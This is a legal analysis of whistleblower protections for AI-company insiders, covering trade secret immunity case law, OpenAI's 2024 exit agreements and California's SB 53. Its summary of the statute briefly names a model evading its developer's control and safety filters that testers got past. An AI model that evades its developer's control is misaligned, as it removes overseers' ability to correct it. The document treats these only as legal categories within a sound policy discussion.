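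Two later defendants had the same difficulty. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), a dismissed employee had emailed documents to himself, and the complaint did not establish that he had given them to a lawyer or taken them to investigate wrongdoing. Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense* describes how a company called Argos defeated a former worker's early request for immunity by alleging that much of what he took had nothing to do with his whistleblower suit. Engineers who copy a whole folder to be safe risk the same allegation.

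A manager dismissed by the drug company Lannett was the first person to use the immunity successfully. She sued for discrimination, and Lannett counterclaimed that she had kept trade secrets on a laptop and disclosed them to her lawyer. The federal court in Philadelphia dismissed the counterclaim in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018). Few other whistleblowers will be in her position, because she made the disclosure under a court order, as Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* points out.

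### FirstEnergy v. Pircio

The most useful ruling for AI companies' staff and contractors is *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the electricity company FirstEnergy comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In July 2020 prosecutors charged the speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives in a corruption case that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. Pircio downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files from a shared workspace and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. The companies alleged that he did this after Clearsulting dismissed him and that some of the files had nothing to do with his work. *FirstEnergy On Alleged Mission to 'Out' Whistleblower to Send Message* (Roth, 2020) reports Pircio's claim that the suit was meant to make an example of him.

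Judge Philip Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims without any exchange of evidence. The companies argued that Pircio might have had other motives, so he had not acted "solely" to report a violation. Calabrese called this speculation. He wrote that even impure motives would not defeat the immunity when the complaint did not allege that Pircio had disclosed the files more widely than the section permits. On this reading, the immunity depends mainly on who received the secret. An engineer who resents her employer can still qualify if she discloses it only to her lawyer and the government.

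The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it improperly. Calabrese replied that the act's definition of "improper means" lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage, but omits exceeding one's permission to view files. Otherwise, he reasoned, a whistleblower could lawfully give documents to the government but be liable for having obtained them. The result is sensible, but the definition introduces its list with "includes," so another judge could decide that downloading files against company rules is also improper.

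Pircio's contract with Clearsulting contained the notice of the immunity. Calabrese held that because the contract incorporated section 1833(b), Clearsulting could not sue him for breach of contract over conduct the section protects. Congress may not have intended the notice to have this effect. Fernhill's engineers could make the same argument if their NDA repeats the section's text, but a brief reference to a policy document might not be enough.

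Calabrese also dismissed the federal computer claim, because Pircio had used access he already had rather than hacking in. Although Pircio won on the immunity, he could still face a second lawsuit in state court over what remained of the contract claim and a claim under Ohio's computer law. He had also agreed to an injunction earlier in the case.

The immunity also covers only the protected disclosure. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), a federal court in Utah protected the disclosure of medical records to a lawyer and the Department of Justice, but not the alleged use of those records to solicit patients and encourage malpractice suits. An engineer who reported Fernhill's memo and then used its findings to improve a competitor's filter would be immune only for reporting it.

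All of these are decisions of trial courts, which other judges are free to reject.

### Why it matters who has to prove the immunity

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit at the start, the judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. If the immunity is an "affirmative defence", which the defendant has to prove, the company can usually survive this stage by leaving the facts that would prove it out of its complaint. The case then moves to discovery, in which both sides demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Even if the engineer eventually wins, she will have paid lawyers for months or years.

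In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Menell objected to the Unum decision. He argued that Congress chose an immunity because the cost of a lawsuit is enough to silence people even if they would win. He compared it to police officers' immunity, which the Supreme Court has described as immunity from suit itself and not merely from liability. He also pointed out that the court's order stopped Loftus from giving documents to the government without permission and made him reveal who already had them. Unum could therefore learn about an investigation that whistleblower laws allow the government to begin in secret.

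Menell proposed a different procedure, in which an employee would swear that she had disclosed the documents only to officials or a lawyer, in confidence, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. The court would then end the trade secret case unless the company had concrete evidence that her statement was false.

The employee usually knows where the copies went, and the company doesn't. Unum could not be expected to prove that Loftus had sent papers elsewhere when it did not know what was in the boxes. A dishonest employee could swear to a false statement and keep the secrets. A court could reduce this risk by allowing questions only about who received the documents and postponing everything else. That would protect the company's secrets while burdening an honest employee much less.

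The text gives some support to both sides. It provides that an individual shall not be "held" liable, which suggests a defence to liability. But another sentence provides that the federal act does not "create a private right of action" for a disclosure that meets the conditions. If the company has no right to sue over such a disclosure, it arguably should have to allege that the disclosure did not meet the conditions. This second provision applies only to the federal claim, so it would not remove a claim under state law.

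Even Calabrese wrote that the immunity is "without question" an affirmative defence. Pircio won early because the companies attached a letter from his lawyer to their own complaint, saying he had shared the documents only with the lawyer and, through the lawyer, with government officials. A more careful company would leave such a letter out. An engineer's lawyer should still send one, because judges can sometimes consider a document that is central to the complaint even if the company does not attach it.

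Suing first can also help an employee. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) notes that Unum's allegations limited what Loftus could argue because the company had filed the case. In *Christian*, the employee's own lawsuit already showed why her lawyer had the documents.

Under the act, an innocent defendant's one remedy for abuse is that a court can make the company pay the defendant's legal fees if it brought the trade secret claim in bad faith. Menell thought Loftus should have received legal fees. But a company can easily show an honest reason to sue if it does not know where its files are.

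### How much an insider may copy

Section 1833(b) does not limit how many documents an insider may take. The limits come mostly from NDA cases, in which judges weigh the employer's contract against the public's interest in learning of wrongdoing.

Mary Cafasso, chief scientist at the military technology company General Dynamics C4 Systems, believed the company was hiding new inventions from the Army, which had a contractual right to use them. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of company data. She then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. During the case, she refused to identify which of the thousands of documents supported her claim, as Judge Gould (2011) recounts in *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems*.

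Cafasso's fraud claim failed because she could not identify a false claim for payment, and the trial court found that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The federal appeals court that covers California affirmed. It saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers who take documents, but did not decide whether to adopt one, because no such exception would cover copying on that scale without regard to relevance. A whistleblower relying on such an exception would have to explain why she reasonably needed to remove the documents. The 2016 immunity would not have changed this result, because the company's claim was for breach of contract.

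Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, copied less material and fared better. He reported suspected wrongdoing to the bank's federal regulator. After he sued the bank for retaliation, it sued him for breach of contract, conversion, unauthorised computer access and other wrongs. The law firm Littler counted thirteen defences based on whistleblower protection in his response.

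In *Erhart v BofI* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the federal court in San Diego let most of the dispute over these defences go to trial. The bank could not use its confidentiality agreement to stop Erhart from informing the SEC, whose rule forbids such agreements. Courthouse News quoted Bashant's reasoning that if the law lets an employee give documents to the government, "the employer cannot then seek to impose tort liability" for doing so.

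Bashant treated the copying separately, requiring Erhart to show that removing each set of documents was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. She accepted that employees may need copies because a company might destroy the originals before an investigation begins, according to Berger Montague (2017). Erhart had also emailed bank information to his mother and opened some on his girlfriend's computer. Outten & Golden's *Erhart v. Botfl Holding, Inc* (2017) explains that a jury could find even this reasonable. The whistleblower laws would not protect leaks to the press, which Erhart denied making, according to Ballard Spahr's *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017).

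A ruling that a jury must decide what was reasonable is only a partial victory. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), Bashant threw out parts of the bank's claims for fraud, negligence, conversion and disloyalty because California's trade secret statute displaces some overlapping claims. Employers in California therefore have less room than Unum had in Massachusetts to restate a trade secret claim as a property claim. But the contract and computer claims remained for trial. According to Docket Alarm, the court set a three-week jury trial for 2022, seven years after Erhart first complained of retaliation.

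### Describing a result, handing over a log, copying the weights

Suppose Fernhill has told the public that its model scored below the danger threshold and that its filter works. An engineer knows both statements are false, so she suspects a violation of law.

She takes the least risk by describing the evaluation result in a confidential letter to California's Attorney General. She can state the score, the date of the test and where Fernhill keeps the report. The immunity covers the disclosure even if the score is a trade secret. Because she has copied nothing, Fernhill has no computer or property claim, though it could still sue over her NDA. The official cannot verify the score from the letter alone but can use the letter to demand the report from Fernhill.

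Suppose the memo about the filter rests on a log of every question the engineers tried and every answer the model gave. The log is stronger evidence than the memo because a government scientist could use it to check whether the engineers were right. Giving it to an official or a lawyer falls within the immunity, but copying it raises the question in *Cafasso* and *Erhart*. The engineer has a good answer if she worked on the test, could open the log with her own account, and copied only the entries about the filter. Her case is stronger still if Fernhill routinely deletes old logs.

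She should give the copy straight to her lawyer and keep none at home. Keeping one is legally risky, and the log also contains the exact questions that get past the filter. She could leave those questions out of the first version she sends and offer them once the agency has a secure way to receive them.

Disclosing the weights would be riskier for the engineer. Section 1833(b) does not distinguish between kinds of trade secrets, so it would literally cover a confidential disclosure of the weights to an official solely to report a violation. But she would first have to copy them, and Fernhill probably restricts access to a few people. If she was not allowed to access the files, she could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the immunity expressly preserves that liability. Even with access, she would struggle to show that she reasonably needed the copy, because the weights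 of a frontier model take up far more than Cafasso's eleven gigabytes and the log is more direct proof of anything they could show about Fernhill's false statements.

Sometimes the model's identity is in dispute, for example if Fernhill tested one version and released another. The engineer could then report the cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file is altered. Investigators could compare it with the hash of the file on Fernhill's servers, so nobody would have to remove the weights from the company.

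## The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

The 2016 immunity helps only people who are willing to speak, and until May 2024 OpenAI gave departing employees a strong financial reason not to. It asked them to sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned.

### How the terms became public

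People who signed could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, as Kelsey Piper reported in a Vox article quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The terms therefore stayed secret until somebody refused to sign. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a chronology by a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, traces the threat to equity to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

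Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He added that he was not completely free to speak because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

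Vox published Piper's article on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that Vox then obtained documents signed by Altman and other senior executives about the equity terms.

OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. OpenAI kept this exception in a July 2024 letter to five senators, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). AIWI counts only five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them from the clause.

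### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously.

They asked AI companies for four commitments:

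- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

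The last request goes well beyond the 2016 immunity, which does not cover disclosures to the public. But the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, staff should try it first. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous employee hotline it had opened in April. The hotline met only part of the second request, because reports went to the company and not to regulators or independent experts.

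### The complaint to the SEC

In a 1 July letter written on their behalf, "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, to investigate OpenAI. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint with the agency, attaching copies of the agreements. Senator Charles Grassley's office gave the letter to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

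The letter alleged that four kinds of terms broke Rule 21F-17(a), the SEC's ban on impeding reports to its staff, and cited earlier cases for each:

| Alleged term | How it could impede a report | Earlier SEC cases cited |
|---|---|---|
| A non-disparagement clause with no exception for reports to the SEC | An employee who reports a violation breaks her promise | Brink's (2022) |
| A duty to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The company learns of the report and can forbid it | KBR (2015), BlueLinx (2016), Guggenheim (2021), Brink's (2022) |
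| A duty to keep the agreement itself confidential | The employee cannot show the SEC an unlawful contract | J.P. Morgan (2024) |
| A waiver of whistleblower awards | The employee takes the same risk for no reward | BlueLinx and Health Net (2016), BlackRock and HomeStreet (2017), among others |

These are allegations. A press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), called the agreements illegal, but no court or agency had ruled on them. The Vox articles independently support part of the first allegation and the third, since they described a lifelong ban on criticism and a duty to keep the agreement secret. The exact wording of the consent and award clauses matters a great deal, but it is hard to judge from outside because the letter summarises the terms without quoting them.

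OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any national, federal, state or local agency. A spokesperson said the company had voided its non-disparagement terms in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Neither answer would necessarily defeat the complaint. An employee whose contract requires consent may believe the contract over the policy. According to the letter, the SEC penalised KBR even though KBR agreed to correct its wording. Voiding the non-disparagement terms would also leave any consent requirement or award waiver in place, unless OpenAI removed those too.

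On 1 August, Grassley (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, wrote to Altman with three questions and asked for answers by 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and could it provide the new versions?
2. How many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, what did they want to disclose, and did OpenAI allow it?
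3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how did each one end?

The second question would test whether OpenAI had used a consent requirement. An answer of "none" would be ambiguous, because employees who fear a refusal may never ask for consent.

The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements, and AIWI's chronology records no public outcome. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not mean it rejected the complaint. OpenAI might have to disclose a significant inquiry if it lists its shares, but Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that, in June 2026, the company had not decided when to list.

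Under the usual five-year limit on penalties, the SEC could also bring a case as late as May 2029 over an agreement from May 2024. Its Foot Locker case shows that it still treats at least one of the alleged terms, the waiver of awards, as a violation.

### What remained after OpenAI dropped the terms

Better contracts could not resolve the June letter's complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried its signatories were "not yet regulated".

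Suppose an engineer leaves Fernhill, and the company releases her from every promise not to criticise it. She can tell a newspaper that she has lost confidence in its safeguards. She still cannot safely give a regulator the memo on the failing filter, because the NDA she signed on her first day covers it and Fernhill may claim it as a trade secret. If she suspects no violation of law, the 2016 immunity does not help her. Kokotajlo was in much the same position. He kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI but still could not freely disclose its confidential information.

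*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example of dangerous conduct that may be legal. A company's tests show that its new model, with some manipulation by the user, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, publicly misrepresents the test results, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold consider it "highly uncertain" that this is illegal, and doubt that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse.

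Their example makes a stronger case about job protection than about trade secrets. The false public statement might give the employee grounds to suspect a violation of consumer protection or securities law. That could protect her from a trade secret suit, but she could still lose her job. California has since protected some reports of danger, but only above a high threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An attack that caused tens of millions of dollars in damage would fall far below that threshold unless it also killed or injured more than 50 people.

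The contracts still mattered, because someone who stands to lose most of her family's wealth has reason to keep quiet even about plainly illegal conduct. Removing that threat makes every existing protection easier to use. But OpenAI removed it voluntarily, and Bullock and Arnold note that its promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms, and that any other developer could propose similar ones.

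Anthropic had used similar terms. In July 2024, after public discussion of its standard severance agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms since 1 June. McCandlish said that Anthropic would not enforce the existing terms and that people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had.

### What the companies now promise

OpenAI first published its internal reporting policy in October 2024. That version was three pages long and focused on misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). In January 2026 the company replaced it with a thirteen-page policy that treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as weak safeguards against known misuse and new risks from a model's capabilities. Fernhill's memo and its bioweapons score would both fit that category.

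Under the new policy, OpenAI (2026), staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company first. This is the opposite of the consent requirement in the SEC complaint. The policy also covers contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI, including people whom California's statute leaves out. Outside authorities here means Congress, agencies that enforce laws and bodies that the law authorises to receive reports. It is unclear whether the federal centre that tests models qualifies, since it does not enforce laws.

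The policy gives less protection to employees who take documents. It classes taking files outside OpenAI's computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. An OpenAI engineer can rely on the policy when she tells an official that a filter fails. If she wants to attach the test log, she has to work out for herself whether a statute protects her.

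OpenAI also handles reports of misconduct and reports of danger differently internally. It may investigate misconduct. For a safety concern, its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation. The process is reasonable for an honest disagreement among researchers, but it gives less assurance to an engineer who believes the decision-makers already know about the danger and have chosen to accept it.

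AIWI had sent OpenAI criticisms of the 2024 policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. It still doubted that staff could enforce the promise against retaliation in court, because most American technology workers' contracts let employers dismiss them at will. It also found no appeals process and little evidence that the compliance team was independent of executives and company lawyers. Even so, if OpenAI sued an employee over a report to an agency, she could use the policy to argue that the company had told her she was free to make it.

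Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable. Reports go to the executive responsible for that policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies, but welcomes its commitment to monitor and review the reporting system.

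Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although Google's general code of conduct prohibits retaliation and covers contractors. xAI told the institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025)).

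The institute also scores companies on whether they state that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent reports about safety. In the January 2026 edition, which AIWI cites, Anthropic scored ten out of ten, and OpenAI and Google each scored seven. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. The score measures what companies state publicly, so a zero does not prove that a company's contracts forbid such reports.

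Some companies have resisted pressure to publish more. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

No published survey shows what share of AI company staff know about these channels or trust them. *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal for open policies, reports from interviews that many insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's system. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures directly. But the appeal does not give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually worried.

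AIWI has since begun an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, with approval from Coventry University's ethics board. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. AIWI has not released results or a sample size. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to verify that they work at one of the six companies. AIWI plans to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

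Figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme give some idea of the risk of reporting internally, though they cover all industries. AIWI reports that about 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers had first raised the matter inside their company, as had 95 percent of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. These percentages describe different groups, so they do not measure how much an internal report raises the risk of retaliation. Part of the gap is to be expected, since a company can hardly punish a confidential report to the SEC that it does not know about.

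## California and New York, 2025 to 2026

California and New York have put into law some of the commitments found in voluntary reporting policies, which a company can withdraw whenever it likes. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws forbid a large developer to break its own published safety framework or to mislead people about catastrophic risk. A finding that once showed only danger can therefore now point to a violation of law, as the 2016 federal trade secret immunity requires.

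### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in every industry. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, an employer may not adopt a rule or policy that stops an employee from giving information to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The section also forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for such a report.

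The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 does not protect contractors, or employees who report dangers that break no law. If a Fernhill engineer thought the failing filter was dangerous but legal, the section did not protect her. It also refers to rules, regulations and policies but not contracts, so a company could argue that it does not apply to an NDA with one employee.

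### What SB 53 adds for insiders

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the California Labor Code. The section protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law, and it bans contract terms and policies that prevent these reports. It also forbids frontier developers from signing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting other lawbreaking under section 1102.5, though it is unclear whether this ban applies to contracts signed before 2026.

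It is unclear how many people are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI reasons that on a broad reading the term covers everyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code's list of such incidents includes unauthorised access to model weights that leads to a loss of property. On a narrow reading, it covers only the safety team, or only the part of that team that deals with catastrophic risk. The two people who wrote Fernhill's memo would probably qualify on either reading, but a sales engineer who came across the memo in a shared folder probably would not.

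The danger must also be very large. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the act's text in AGORA, the model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
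- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Fernhill's bioweapons score and its memo both concern the first of these. The score suggests that the model could give expert-level help, and the memo explains how a user could obtain it. The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it applies even though Fernhill's model is unreleased. Fernhill could argue that the same information is already public, because the act excludes risks from material that anyone can find in similar form elsewhere.

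LawAI notes that the definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large, and deaths that occur in many separate incidents. An employee who expects 49 deaths has no protection under the danger ground. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't calculate the harm from a new kind of risk. It helps that an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger, but she still needs some idea of its scale.

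A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act does not define "federal authority". The federal centre that tests AI models probably counts, but LawAI doubts that members of Congress do. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although developers send it their incident reports. An employee who suspects a violation of law can still report it to that office under section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency.

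A dismissed employee also has a better chance of returning to work quickly than under most whistleblower laws. A court can issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether her dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

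Large developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month and tell its officers and directors, except any accused in a report, about the reports at least every quarter. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she meets the stricter test of reasonable cause. LawAI therefore warns that an employee who acted in good faith could lose both her anonymity and her legal claim.

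### The case for a narrow law

According to the California State Assembly's (2025) July analysis, the bill then protected contractors as well as employees and set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final act protects a narrower group but has a lower threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

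LawAI criticizes the result but sees advantages in protecting reports of danger only when they come from people who work on safety incidents. These people are probably the best judges of the risk, so the Attorney General should receive better-informed reports. The limit also means that fewer people have legal protection for taking sensitive technical material out of the company. It matters less than it first appears, because any employee can use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53.

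None of this justifies leaving out contractors. LawAI notes that frontier companies often rely on them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The contractor Fernhill hired to break the filter knows more about it than most of the company's employees. A law meant to produce well-informed reports should cover her, and could do so without covering every supplier.

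The penalties are also weak. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower rules, while a false statement about catastrophic risk can cost a large developer $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. An employee's lawsuit for damages is a stronger deterrent, but it depends on her willingness to sue.

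LawAI's most serious objection is that the state may lack the power to act on a report. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. If the tester submits the memo only as evidence of a danger, the state may learn that the filter fails without being able to order a repair.

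### What developers must send and may redact

Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services must give only staff who need to know access to the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

California's public records law does not apply to these submissions or to reports from covered employees. But the state can pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but this requirement doesn't forbid sharing a secret. A covered employee's report on Fernhill's score could therefore lawfully reach a federal agency that had never asked Fernhill for the score.

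A large developer must publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new model, a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This permission to redact covers only published documents, so Fernhill could not use it to black out part of a confidential summary for the state, though Fernhill decides how much detail the summary contains.

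Hattingh, writing two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, objected that the bill gave nobody a way to check or contest a redaction. A company could therefore redact doubtful cases without anyone testing its claim. He proposed two changes:

- A developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them.
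- The developer would submit its redactions and its reasons to the Attorney General, who could challenge them after giving the company a hearing.

Federal law on hazardous chemicals already works somewhat like the second proposal, and it also lets members of the public petition for a challenge. SB 53 as enacted includes neither proposal.

The state still has some ways to challenge the redactions. The act permits only "necessary" ones, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". If Fernhill redacted the memo's conclusion only to avoid embarrassment, the state could argue that the published report did not comply. The Attorney General would first have to learn what the redacted text said. He could try to subpoena the full text, and any Fernhill employee who knew that the redaction was unjustified could report it as a suspected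 violation. Both are slow substitutes for the routine review that Hattingh proposed, but the five-year retention rule at least preserves the evidence.

### How a safety finding becomes a suspected violation

For most of AI's history, no statute governed how developers managed catastrophic risk, so an employee who found a danger had to connect it to some other violation, such as a lie to investors. SB 53 requires developers to be truthful about catastrophic risk and to follow a published framework, so a safety finding can now directly reveal a violation.

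An employee who reports a suspected breach to an official in confidence can therefore claim the 2016 immunity, and section 1102.5 protects her job.

**The memo** qualifies most easily. If Fernhill has publicly said that its filter blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, the memo is evidence that the statement is false. Even if Fernhill has said nothing about the filter, its framework must describe how it reviews safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. Suppose the framework promises that no model above the bioweapons threshold will be widely used internally until its safeguards have passed a test. If hundreds of staff already use the new model, the memo suggests that Fernhill has broken that promise.

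The date on the memo matters because the act excuses statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. If Fernhill praised the filter on Monday and its engineers discovered the failure on Wednesday, Monday's statement was probably lawful, but repeating it on Friday would be much harder to defend. The engineer needs only a suspicion to be immune, so she does not have to resolve this question.

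The evaluation result alone does not show a violation, because a developer may lawfully train a model that exceeds its own danger threshold. The result becomes evidence of a violation if the framework requires a step once a model exceeds the threshold, such as stronger security, and Fernhill has not taken it. An engineer who reports the result should therefore quote the relevant promise and explain what Fernhill failed to do.

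Such a report rarely needs to include the model weights. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft. An engineer who finds that anyone in the building can copy them could report that Fernhill is not following its published security practices. A list of the people with access would be better evidence than a copy of the weights.

The strength of this protection depends on what the company promised. A framework that commits Fernhill to "appropriate" safeguards is hard to violate, so a finding is less likely to suggest a violation. Lawyers have a reason to advise vague promises because the act penalises broken ones. Developers with revenue below $500 million do not have to publish a framework, but the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk still applies to them. They face no civil penalty under the act for breaking that ban, but an employee who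 reports a false statement can still claim the immunity because the employee suspects a violation.

Outsiders may not know which companies the act covers, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Other companies have probably qualified since then with later models, and an engineer who worked on a training run may know better than state officials whether her employer has crossed the computing threshold.

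### California's trade secret statute

California's trade secret statute gives no immunity to an engineer who falls outside the federal statute's immunity, but she may have another defence. The state's litigation privilege, in section 47 of the Civil Code, protects many statements made in official proceedings, including complaints that ask an agency to investigate. Section 3426.11, part of the trade secret statute, withdraws that privilege only when a person voluntarily and intentionally discloses a trade secret, without the owner's permission, to the owner's competitor or potential competitor, or to someone acting for one. This exception does not cover a confidential report to the Attorney General.

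Fernhill's safety tester could therefore argue that the privilege covers her report even if she suspects no violation of law. Fernhill could answer that a warning about a danger that breaks no law does not request an official proceeding, since the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on it. The privilege protects what she tells the official, but not the copying of files. Section 3426.11 also provides that it does not impair private persons' ability to report a private business's improper activities, but that sentence only limits the section itself and doesn't create an immunity from a trade secret claim. When the tester does suspect a violation, she can rely on the federal immunity and needs the privilege less.

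### New York's RAISE Act

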